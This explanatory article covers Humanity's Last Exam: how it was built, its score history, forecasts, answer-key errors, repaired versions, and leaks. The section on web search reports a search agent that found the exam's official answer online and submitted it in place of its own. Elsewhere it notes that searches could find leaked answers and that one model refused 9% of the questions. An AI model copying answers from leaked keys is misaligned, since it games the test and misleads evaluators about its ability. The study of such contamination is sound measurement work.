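# When AI will saturate Humanity's Last Exam, and what that would mean

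## What the exam is and what its makers said about high scores

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, released it in January 2025, when the best models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% when allowed to use tools such as web search or code execution. People now disagree about how much further scores can rise before the exam stops being useful, and what a score that high would show about a model.

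Testers call a test saturated when the best models score so near its highest attainable mark that the test can no longer distinguish between them. The usual example is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), an older test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in fields such as philosophy, medicine and law. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) reported that by the end of 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 88% on MMLU and its o1 had reached 92.3%. The highest attainable mark on a large test like this is often below 100% because some answers in the answer key are wrong, so a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research told Pillay that, past a point, "more capable models will not give you significantly higher scores".

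Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, had also led the work on MMLU. *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) traces the new exam to a conversation in which Elon Musk looked at the MMLU questions, called them undergraduate level, and said he wanted ones a world-class expert could do. HLE may already be getting replaced, as MMLU was. The independent tester Artificial Analysis now lists HLE as a legacy evaluation and uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, in its current index (*Intelligence Benchmarking*).

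### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

CAIS and Scale AI asked outside experts to write the questions and offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the test. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

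Every question had to be original, unambiguous and closed-ended, with one short, fixed answer that a machine could mark. A quick web search was not supposed to turn up the answer. Contributors sent a written solution with each answer. The organisers refused questions that were matters of opinion or related to weapons of mass destruction.

Each question then had to pass a difficulty filter. Before a contributor could submit it, the organisers' platform tested it on the leading models of 2024: GPT-4o, o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if at most one model got it right, since a model might guess correctly. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Some attempts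 were revisions of earlier questions, because the organisers encouraged contributors to adjust details, such as the number of answer choices, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

The filter detects only disagreement between the models and the answer key. A question that is too hard for the models passes, but an easy question with a wrong key also passes, because the models' correct answers are marked wrong. Only people could tell these two kinds of question apart.

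Scale AI found reviewers with graduate degrees through its Outlier platform, and they chose submissions in their own fields to review. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews against a standard scoring guide, and its contributor revised it in response. This round produced about 6,000 candidate questions. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers they had trained approved the questions that went into the exam.

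The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and asked them to concentrate on whether the question followed the guidelines. Five minutes is not enough to redo a long calculation in somebody else's specialism, and errors got through. After the launch, the organisers ran a bounty programme for members of the public who found them.

In December 2024 Summer Yue, then Scale AI's director of research, told Pillay that the exam should have 20 to 50 times as many questions as FrontierMath, a mathematics test with about 300 problems. That would have meant at least 6,000 questions, but Phan and colleagues counted 3,000 in the first version of their preprint. Scale Labs' page about the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives 2,700 public questions at the end of the review. The makers settled on 2,500 on 3 April 2025, after removing questions with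 errors confirmed by the bounty programme and a batch of searchable questions. To find the searchable ones, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search engine and wrongly without one, then checked by hand whether the answer was easy to find. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. Models scored about the same on the new version as on the old.

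The makers also keep an unpublished, held-out set of questions to detect overfitting. If a developer trains a model on the public questions, on purpose or by accident, the model will do better on those than on held-out questions of equal difficulty. The size of the gap gives an idea of how much of the model's score comes from memorization. Scale Labs reports no scores on the held-out set, so outsiders cannot make the comparison.

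### The questions and the marking

About 76% of the questions call for an exact answer, such as a number or a short phrase. The other 24% are multiple choice, with five or more options. About 14% of all questions require the model to read an image as well as text. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, followed by biology and medicine (11%), computer science and AI (10%), physics (9%) and the humanities and social sciences (9%). An HLE score therefore largely reflects performance in mathematics, even though the exam covers many subjects.

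Hummingbirds have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon that attaches one of the tail muscles. One published sample question, from ecology, asks how many paired tendons this bone supports. To answer it, someone has to know the muscles of a bird's tail in detail, find the right anatomical description, or dissect a hummingbird. Once they have the fact, there is almost nothing left to reason about. Another sample, from computer science and also worth one mark, defines a random process that moves along the edges of a graph and asks for which kinds of graph the process settles into a uniform distribution. The solver needs a short proof about which states the process can reach, and no rare fact will help.

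Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks the responses. The makers give it the question, the response and the answer key, and ask whether the final answer matches the key, allowing for equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal. They instruct it not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. This makes the marking cheap and fairly uniform, but it also means that responses are marked against the key even when the key is wrong.

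The makers also ask each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%. They group the answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, with larger groups counting for more. A model that got 5% of the questions right would have an error of 85 points if it stated 90% confidence on every question, and an error of zero if it stated 5%.

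### The first scores

The table gives the results for the first five models on the final set of 2,500 questions, with the makers' margins of error. The figures come from the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in *Nature* in 2026 under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

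| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Part of the difficulty filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 ± 0.6 | 89 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 ± 0.8 | 84 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 ± 0.8 | 88 | Yes |
| o1 | 8.0 ± 1.1 | 83 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only subset) | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 73 | No |

The makers point out that these scores are low partly by design. They had used four of the five models to filter the questions, removing nearly everything those models could answer. In principle, those models should have scored zero on the exact-answer questions. They did a little better because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question, so it sometimes gets one right that it missed during the filtering.

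The filter seems to have pushed GPT-4o's score below what random guessing would earn. Someone who left every exact-answer question blank and picked at random among five options on the rest would score about 4.8%, or somewhat less where there are more options. The model scored 2.7%, probably because the filter had selected multiple-choice questions on which GPT-4o and its contemporaries tended to choose a wrong option. The makers warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress, which seems right. A new model that is no better than the old ones but makes different mistakes could gain a few points merely because nobody had filtered the questions against it.

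The exam's design only partly explains the low scores. DeepSeek-R1 was not used to filter the questions, yet it scored only 8.5% on the text-only subset (it cannot read images). The questions were evidently hard for a model outside the filter too, though one model of the same generation is weak evidence. The filter also does not explain the models' confidence. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89 points, so it must have claimed near certainty for most of its wrong answers.

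### What the makers expected, and what they said it would mean

Because models had quickly gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on earlier tests, Phan and colleagues thought it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% on HLE by the end of 2025. They gave no probability, and a best score of 30% at the end of that year would not have refuted their claim.

The exam's makers said that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, along with cutting-edge scientific knowledge. It would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously or that it was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. They gave the reason that HLE consists of structured academic problems and leaves out open-ended research and creative problem-solving.

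The exam's name implies a bolder claim, which Phan and colleagues made in the preprint by calling HLE "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". They apparently thought nobody could write a harder exam of this sort once models had mastered questions at the limit of human expertise. When the exam launched, *The New York Times* summed up their view as being that people may soon be unable to create tests hard enough for AI models, in a line quoted by NextDraft's *Machine Learning Curve*. The claim was only about exams, and Phan and colleagues expected other kinds of benchmark to follow.

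By January 2026 the makers had toned this down. The *Nature* version drops the word "final" and calls HLE "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark". Its introduction explains that the letters originally stood for Humanity's Last Exam, then keeps to the abbreviation. The paper also omits the 50% forecast and the five-minute clause, although it still says that reviewers did not have to verify solutions in full. The missing forecast probably means little, because its date had passed by the time the paper appeared. The loss of "final" is more telling, though it is not clear whether the makers or the journal wanted the milder word, and Scale Labs still describes HLE as designed to be "the last academic exam of its kind for AI". The paper keeps the limits on what a high score would show almost word for word. It also announces HLE-Rolling, a version that the makers would keep revising, so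 that researchers have a test to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the level above which errors in the exam hide any further improvement.

The makers spoke more loosely in interviews. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, spoke to CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos on launch day, 23 January 2025 (also covered in Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S*, 2025). According to GoTranscript's transcript, he said that no model scored above 10% on the new exam and that AGI was two to four years away. By AGI he meant a system that can use a computer as a person does and do the work of a capable remote employee. He did not connect this forecast to HLE or predict how long the exam would last.

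In Scale AI's announcement of the first results, Hendrycks said that nobody could predict the pace of progress. Hendrycks gave the example of MATH, a set of competition problems that Hendrycks had released in 2021, when the best model scored less than 10%. Few people then expected scores above 90% within three years, but that is what happened. HLE showed that some expert questions were still beyond the models, Hendrycks said, and added, "We will see how long that lasts." Hendrycks was more willing to give the press a figure. According to eWeek's *Can AI Pass Humanity's Ultimate Intelligence Test?*, Hendrycks suspected that scores could pass 50% by the end of the year.

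McKenna also reports Hendrycks as saying that once models score above 50%, it is safe to say that humans have met their match in this regard. The preprint does not give the 50% mark that meaning. McKenna goes on to suggest that the clock would then be ticking towards AGI, but that is McKenna's own inference, and it is hard to reconcile with the limits that Hendrycks and his co-authors had put in writing a few weeks earlier. Phan and colleagues never said what score counts as "high accuracy". The 50% mark was the closest any of the makers came to offering a threshold, and forecasters adopted it as the one to watch.

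## Forecasts of the 50% mark and the scores that followed

People were betting on the 50% mark within two months of the exam's release. The best score at the time was 26.6%, which OpenAI announced in February 2025 for Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Frank Downing, a director of research at the investment firm ARK Invest, said in Fortune (2025) that even this score could look tiny if later models improved on HLE as fast as weaker ones had improved on older tests.

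On 18 March 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users to predict the highest score on the full exam before 2026 (*What will be the best score by an AI*, 2025). The median of their combined forecast fell from 64.6% with 14 forecasters to 55.4% with 24 and 50.1% with 60. The forecast gave an even chance of a score between 50.6% and 75.1% with 14 forecasters, and between 39% and 61.1% with 60.

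Over the summer, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, grew more confident instead. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* divided the possible scores into ten brackets. The combined chance of the brackets from 50% upwards rose from 37% in May 2025 to 57% by August, while the 30–40% bracket, the traders' favourite in May at 22%, fell to 13%. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had come out in the meantime and scored much higher than Deep Research, which probably explains most of the change.

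A second Manifold market, *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?*, covered almost the same event. In May its traders put the chance of a score above 50% at 55%, so the two markets were 18 points apart. They had 55 and 66 traders, none of them risking money, and prices that far apart are weak evidence of what well-informed people believed. By early December the second market had 108 traders, and its estimated chance of a score above 50% had fallen to 11%.

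Both markets listed Scale AI's leaderboard as their main source. One trader asked whether a model that used tools or searched the web would count, and another replied that an AI with tools is still an AI. The rules did not cover this, and whether a model had passed 50% by the end of the year turned out to depend on whether such scores counted.

### The record, with the settings kept apart

Developers reported all the scores in this table except one. Most of the with-tools figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, a list by the video-call company Zoom that links each score to the developer's announcement. It lists scores on the full set separately from scores on the text-only subset of 2,158 questions, on which models usually score higher.

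| Date | System | Full set, with tools (%) | Full set, no tools (%) | Text-only, with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Feb 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 26.6 | – | – |
| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 38.6 | – | 41.0 |
| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4 | – | 50.7 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 35.2 | 24.8 | 41.7 |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | – | – | 44.9 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8 | 37.5 | – |
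| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 50.0 | – | – |
| 29 Dec 2025 | Zoom Federated AI | 53.0 | – | 55.2 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | – | – |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7 | 56.8 | – |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 64.5 | 59.0 | – |
| 23 Oct 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.0 | – | – |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2 | – | – |

The exception is GPT-5's text-only score, which Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, measured for its launch post *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*. The post also repeats OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 on the full set and xAI's text-only figure for Grok 4. The other no-tools scores come from pages that copied them from developers' tables: Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full* for Gemini 3 Pro, Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on the exam for Claude Mythos Preview, and Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* for the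 June models. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* took the Kimi K3.1 Pro score from Moonshot's launch table. Anthropic reported the last figure in November.

Outside testers get lower scores. When Artificial Analysis ran HLE on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it got 53%, six points below Anthropic's no-tools figure. The model refused 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, which some exam questions evidently triggered. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 61.4%, in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, which uses the text-only subset. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 59.1%.

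Scores on the official leaderboard, run by Scale Labs, are lower still. On 24 November 2026 its top entry scored 54.8% (±1.9 points) and the next 46.5%. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced a score of 74.2%, nearly 20 points above the top entry. Part of the gap is due to tools, because the official leaderboard focuses on models working without them. Delay may also contribute, since a new model does not appear until Scale has tested it.

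### What tools add to a score

OpenAI's 26.6% was about three times the best score in the exam makers' first table, but the models in that table had no search engine. Much of the jump came from this change in conditions, so comparing the two scores alone would overstate how much the models had improved.

Moonshot AI's November 2025 post on K2 Thinking is a good example of how developers presented their HLE scores. It opens with a "state-of-the-art" 44.9% on HLE with tools, which let the model search, browse and run code for up to 120 steps on a question. Moonshot listed the model's score without tools as 23.9%, slightly below GPT-5's 26.3%. Both K2 Thinking scores are for the text-only subset, though the post's opening mentions only the exam as a whole.

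The claim to a record also depended on which models K2 Thinking was compared with. It outscored GPT-5 (41.7%) and Grok 4 (38.6%) in Moonshot's own text-only tests, though xAI had announced 41.0% for Grok 4. But Grok 4 Heavy had scored 50.7% on the text-only questions four months earlier. Moonshot reported 51.0% for its own Heavy mode, which merges eight simultaneous attempts. According to a footnote, the ordinary model would have scored 51.3% if Hugging Face, a website where its searches could find leaked answers, had not been blocked.

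The effect of tools is clearest for models scored on the full set both with and without them. In the next table, the figures for Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a model description from July 2026, and those for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from Wizwand. The last column divides the gain from tools by the share of questions the model got wrong without them.

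| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of earlier misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 10.4 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 43.2 | 12.4 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1 | 50.2 | 20.1 | 29 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 | 22 |
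| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 58.0 | 13.5 | 24 |

Tools add the fewest points to the models that score highest without them, mainly because those models have fewer misses left to recover. Tools recovered 14% of GPT-5's misses in 2025 and 18% of Mythos Preview's in 2026 (last column), so the smaller gains in points aren't evidence that search is becoming less useful. The Kimi models gain more from tools than most. They may know fewer obscure facts, or Moonshot may have trained them harder at searching, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

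### Whether a model passed 50% in 2025

Grok 4 Heavy, using tools, passed 50% on the text-only questions on 9 July 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro scored exactly 50.0% on the full set with tools on 11 December, and Zoom's system, which combines several models, reached 53.0% two days before the year ended. The best score without tools by then was Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5%. That model still led CAIS's dashboard on 2 February 2026 with 38.3%, the starting figure in Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026).

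The bracket market on Manifold relied on Scale's leaderboard, so its rules pointed to the 30–40% bracket, which traders had been abandoning over the summer. The correct resolution of the other Manifold market is less clear. Its rules accepted Scale's leaderboard "or other credible sources" and were based on the highest score by "any AI model". GPT-5.2 Pro's 50.0% was not above 50%, so a yes would require accepting Zoom's announcement about its own system and treating a combination of models as one model.

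The Metaculus forecasters did well if scores with tools count, since their later median of 50.1% was within three points of Zoom's score. They were too optimistic if only scores without tools count, because 38.3% is just below the range they had given a 50% chance. Their earlier median of 64.6% was too high either way. The exam makers' guess of more than 50% was right only for scores with tools.

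Claude Mythos Preview appears to have been the first model to pass 50% on the full set without tools, scoring 56.8% on 7 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had fallen short in February, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, although it scored 53.4% with tools. Most other leading models stayed below 50% for some time after April. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 46.9% and GPT-5.5 at 41.4% in April, and Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% in late May.

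### The Polymarket contracts on Claude

On Polymarket, people bet real money on whether any Claude model would reach a given HLE score by 30 June 2026. Each contract paid a dollar if a model reached the score and nothing otherwise, so a price of 8 cents implied a chance of about 8%. On 8 June, a contract cost 4 cents for a score of 55%, 8 cents for 50%, and 23 cents for 45%, according to Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%*.

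Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Traders priced even a 45% score for Claude as unlikely, but they were not necessarily misjudging its ability, because only results on Scale's leaderboard counted. The 55% contract would pay out only if Scale tested one of Anthropic's strongest models and published a high enough result within about three weeks. No model on the leaderboard had reached 55% even by 24 November, so that contract expired worthless.

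### Forecasts still open

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asks forecasters to predict the highest score on CAIS's dashboard on 18 December 2026. On 6 February, the question's first day, the crowd put the chance of a score from 50% up to 55% at 34%, from 55% up to 65% at 45%, and from 65% up to 75% at 21%. It gave no chance to a score below 50% or to one of 75% or more. If the scores on CAIS's dashboard are close to those on Scale's board, the result will be near 55%.

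Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, also resolves its contracts using CAIS's dashboard, with a deadline at the end of 2026. Prices that Octagon AI collected around late May implied an 87% chance of a score of at least 50%, a 56% chance of at least 60%, a 21% chance of at least 75%, and a 6% chance of at least 85%. They also implied a 7% chance of at least 90%, which is impossible because any score that high also counts as at least 85%. The inconsistency is probably due to thin trading, as people had bought only 350 contracts in all.

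Manifold's *Will AI achieve 85% or higher on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark* stood at 61% in February 2026, with an end-of-year deadline and only seven traders. Its rules are looser than Kalshi's because a preprint can settle it. The best reported score is 74.2%, so a yes now requires a gain of almost 11 points in less than four weeks. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* gave each pair of years from 2026–27 to 2038–39 a 14% to 16% chance. Such even odds are close to those of a market before informed trading begins, and only three people had traded in this one.

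### Extending the line

The scores are a better guide than most of these prices. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% with tools on 5 February 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on 9 November, a rise of 21.1 points, or about 2.3 points a month. At that rate, the best score would reach 80% in late January 2027 and 90% in early June.

The starting date makes a large difference, however, because more than half of the rise came in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If we count from Mythos Preview in April instead, the rate is 1.3 points a month and the projected date for 90% is later, in November 2027.

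A straight line also fails in the long run because it would pass 100% in October 2027. One alternative is to extrapolate the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds rose from 1.13 in February to 2.88 in November, a rate that doubles them about every seven months. If they keep growing at that rate, the score never exceeds 100%, and each further point takes longer as the score approaches 100%.

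| Assumption | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points a month, the rate since February 2026 | Late January 2027 | Early June 2027 |
| 1.3 points a month, the rate since April 2026 | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| Odds double about every seven months | February 2027 | October 2027 |

The methods give fairly similar dates for 80% but differ by five months on 90%. Three factors favor the later dates. Scores will rise more slowly as they approach the ceiling set by wrong answer keys. The questions still unanswered are ones that every model so far has tended to miss, so those left get harder on average with each new record. Some of the early gains also came from first giving models search and code tools, which developers can do only once.

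Moonshot's results, by contrast, suggest that scores still had room to rise. Kimi K3 scored 56.0% in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 70.0% in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as the older one with substantially more computing power spent on the last stage of training, so the 14-point gain in little over three months did not require a new base model. But Moonshot was catching up to Anthropic, which had reached 64.5% before Kimi K3 came out, and a company that is behind can gain quickly on questions that others have shown to be answerable.

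All of these dates are for scores that developers report for models using tools. The top score on Scale's leaderboard rose from 46.4% in early May to 54.8% in late November, again about 1.3 points a month, but from a much lower starting point. At that pace, a model would not reach 80% there until mid-2028.

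## How wrong answers, web search and leaked questions distort the scores

A projected date for reaching 80% or 90% means little unless enough of the answers are right for a model to earn that score honestly. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, began to doubt the official answers after testing its own agents on HLE's biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025, its researchers Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*.

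The audit covered the text-only questions in those two subjects. Human experts and the company's literature-search tools compared each official answer and its written solution with published research. For 29% of the questions (±3.7 points), they found peer-reviewed evidence that directly contradicted the answer.

One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made five atoms. The auditors objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists think it is too reactive to count as noble, and that published figures for the noble gases in terrestrial matter don't include it.

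Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. The auditors interpreted the American pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials, and an independent expert agreed that an ampule should be used immediately. The auditors suspected that the contributor had relied on a misleading slide deck from a California pharmacy board meeting. AI search agents often find the same deck and give the same wrong answer.

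### Why the makers' figure is lower

In response, Phan and colleagues commissioned their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and added the result to their preprint. They put the expert disagreement rate (the share of questions on which reviewing experts do not accept the answer key) at about 18%. The rate would be 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to count against a question.

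*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* estimates an error rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. Students from leading American universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions, then discussed each suspected error with the organisers and the original contributors until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused problems and repeated the review on another 200. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

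The 25% figure falls just outside FutureHouse's margin of error, so the two sides found nearly the same amount of dissent, but they disagree about how much dissent makes an answer wrong. FutureHouse counted a conflict with the literature as an error. The makers reply that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and appear in no paper, that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper the others had missed, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option given. These are fair points, but the last doesn't apply to questions without options, such as the one about the ampule. The makers' procedure also considers the view of the contributor, who has a reason to defend the answer.

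### Why a difficulty filter collects mistakes

An example from computer science shows how an easy question could get into the exam. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. A contributor asked what share of the draft gets accepted if the same model does both jobs. In theory the answer is exactly 1, because the drafting and checking models are identical. The contributor's answer was "less than 1", because of small rounding differences between two ways of running the calculation on a chip. A model that gave the theoretical answer would have been marked wrong, so the question would have passed the difficulty filter.

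A low error rate among submissions can become a high one among the questions that pass the screening. Suppose that 4% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys (an assumption, since nobody has published the real figure) and that the models' answers never matched those keys. Then 2,800 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or about 22%, would have wrong keys before any human review. The other 10,200 would be the 15% of correctly keyed questions that the models could not answer.

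The problem gets worse as the models used for filtering get better. If they could answer all but 5% of the correctly keyed questions, and 4% of submissions still had wrong keys, about 45% of the questions that passed the filter would have wrong keys. Anyone who builds a harder successor to HLE in the same way will therefore need much more careful reviewers. On the 4% assumption, HLE's reviewers reduced the share of questions with wrong keys from 22% to about 15%. That reduction is modest, but about what one would expect from reviewers who did not have to spend more than five minutes checking a solution.

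### The highest honest score

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the share of correctly keyed questions that a model gets right, and *m* the share of wrongly keyed questions on which its answer happens to match the key. Then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

A model that is always right has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*. If *e* is 15.4%, as the makers estimate, that score is 84.6%, just short of the 85% in Manifold's question.

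Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. If it matched none of the wrong answer keys, it got about 88% of the questions with correct keys right, and it has about ten points left to gain instead of 26.

A score well above the ceiling would need an explanation. To reach 90%, a model would have to match at least 35% of the disputed answer keys. The experts may have been wrong to dispute those keys, in which case the ceiling is higher than estimated. The model may also have made the same mistake as the question's contributor, as a search agent could by finding the pharmacy slides. If neither happened, the model has probably seen the answer key.

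### Repaired versions of the exam

FutureHouse released the questions that passed its checks as HLE Bio/Chem Gold, which covers only those two subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. First, outside experts checked each question, answer and written solution, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. In-house reviewers then approved 668 questions unchanged. Second, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, with further suggestions from models, and the in-house experts chose the final versions. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 whose validity the team could not settle.

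These counts do not mean that 73% of the exam is faulty. Many of the revised questions had faults only in the written solution, which is not used in marking. The unresolved ones are often in subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the team did not attempt repairs because correctness was too hard to establish.

The model scores are more informative. The table gives the team's results on text-only questions and leaves out the unresolved distinction between kinds of fault. "Edited" questions are those where the team changed the question or the answer. The last column shows how much of its score on the repaired questions a model had lost because of the original wording or answer key. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, got 19.0% of them right before the repairs and 48.9% after, so it had lost 61% of the marks it could have earned.

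| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, repaired (%) | Edited questions, original (%) | Edited questions, repaired (%) | Marks lost on edited questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 71 |
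| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 83 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 81 |

These figures give a second estimate of the ceiling. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the whole set and 29.9 on the edited questions, so the edited questions must make up about 26% of the total. Results for four other models imply the same share, and those for the remaining two imply 24% and 29%. If the original versions reduced models' marks on those questions by 60% to 83%, then 16% to 22% of the exam's marks were unattainable, which would put the ceiling between 78% and 84%.

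The estimate could be too high or too low. Models helped propose the repaired answers, so the new key may agree with models too often. But the 689 unresolved questions kept their original answers, and some of those are surely wrong. Still, two teams using different methods found similar ceilings, and Fable 5.2 is already within about four to ten points of them.

The table also fits the account of the filter. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 43% of the repaired questions correctly but about 24% of the rest. Many of the repaired questions were evidently easy ones that had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong, though the help from models and the unresolved questions may explain some of the gap.

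Repairs also made the models look better calibrated. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the edited questions fell from 63 points to 28. Much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions was therefore justified confidence in correct answers that had been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

HLE-Diamond is the makers' own repaired version of the exam, cleaned and refined with input from researchers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half of its 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include images. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, against 61.4% on the older text-only set. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two directly, since Diamond has images and a different selection of questions. If the two sets were equally hard and Diamond had no wrong answer keys, the difference would mean that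 wrong keys had lowered the model's score on the old set by about a tenth. Diamond's questions are public, like the original ones, so cleaning the keys does not prevent leaks.

### Answers found on the web

A model that can search the web may find the exam itself. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI tested for this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), using three agents from the search company Perplexity. They ran each agent on all of HLE in May and June 2025, logged every page it retrieved, and flagged any Hugging Face address containing "hle". Each agent retrieved a copy of the exam while answering 80 to 86 questions, about 3.4% of the total. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and submitted that instead.

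Sonar Deep Research, the most thorough of the agents, scored 20 points higher on the affected questions than on the others. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, a drop of that size on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall exam score by only about half a point.

Half a point is too low as a general estimate because the check caught only one website. When the researchers limited searches to pages published before the exam's release, scores dropped, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research. Some of the later pages may have discussed or reproduced HLE questions, but others may have been ordinary new research. Perplexity's date filter is also imperfect, so the experiment cannot show precisely how much leaks raised scores.

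Moonshot's results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest a much larger effect, since blocking Hugging Face lowered its text-only score by 6.4 points. A model that searches this persistently has more chances to find a copy of the questions. By contrast, Han and colleagues found that agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's previews. Because the effect varies so much between agents, subtracting a fixed amount would not correct all with-tools scores.

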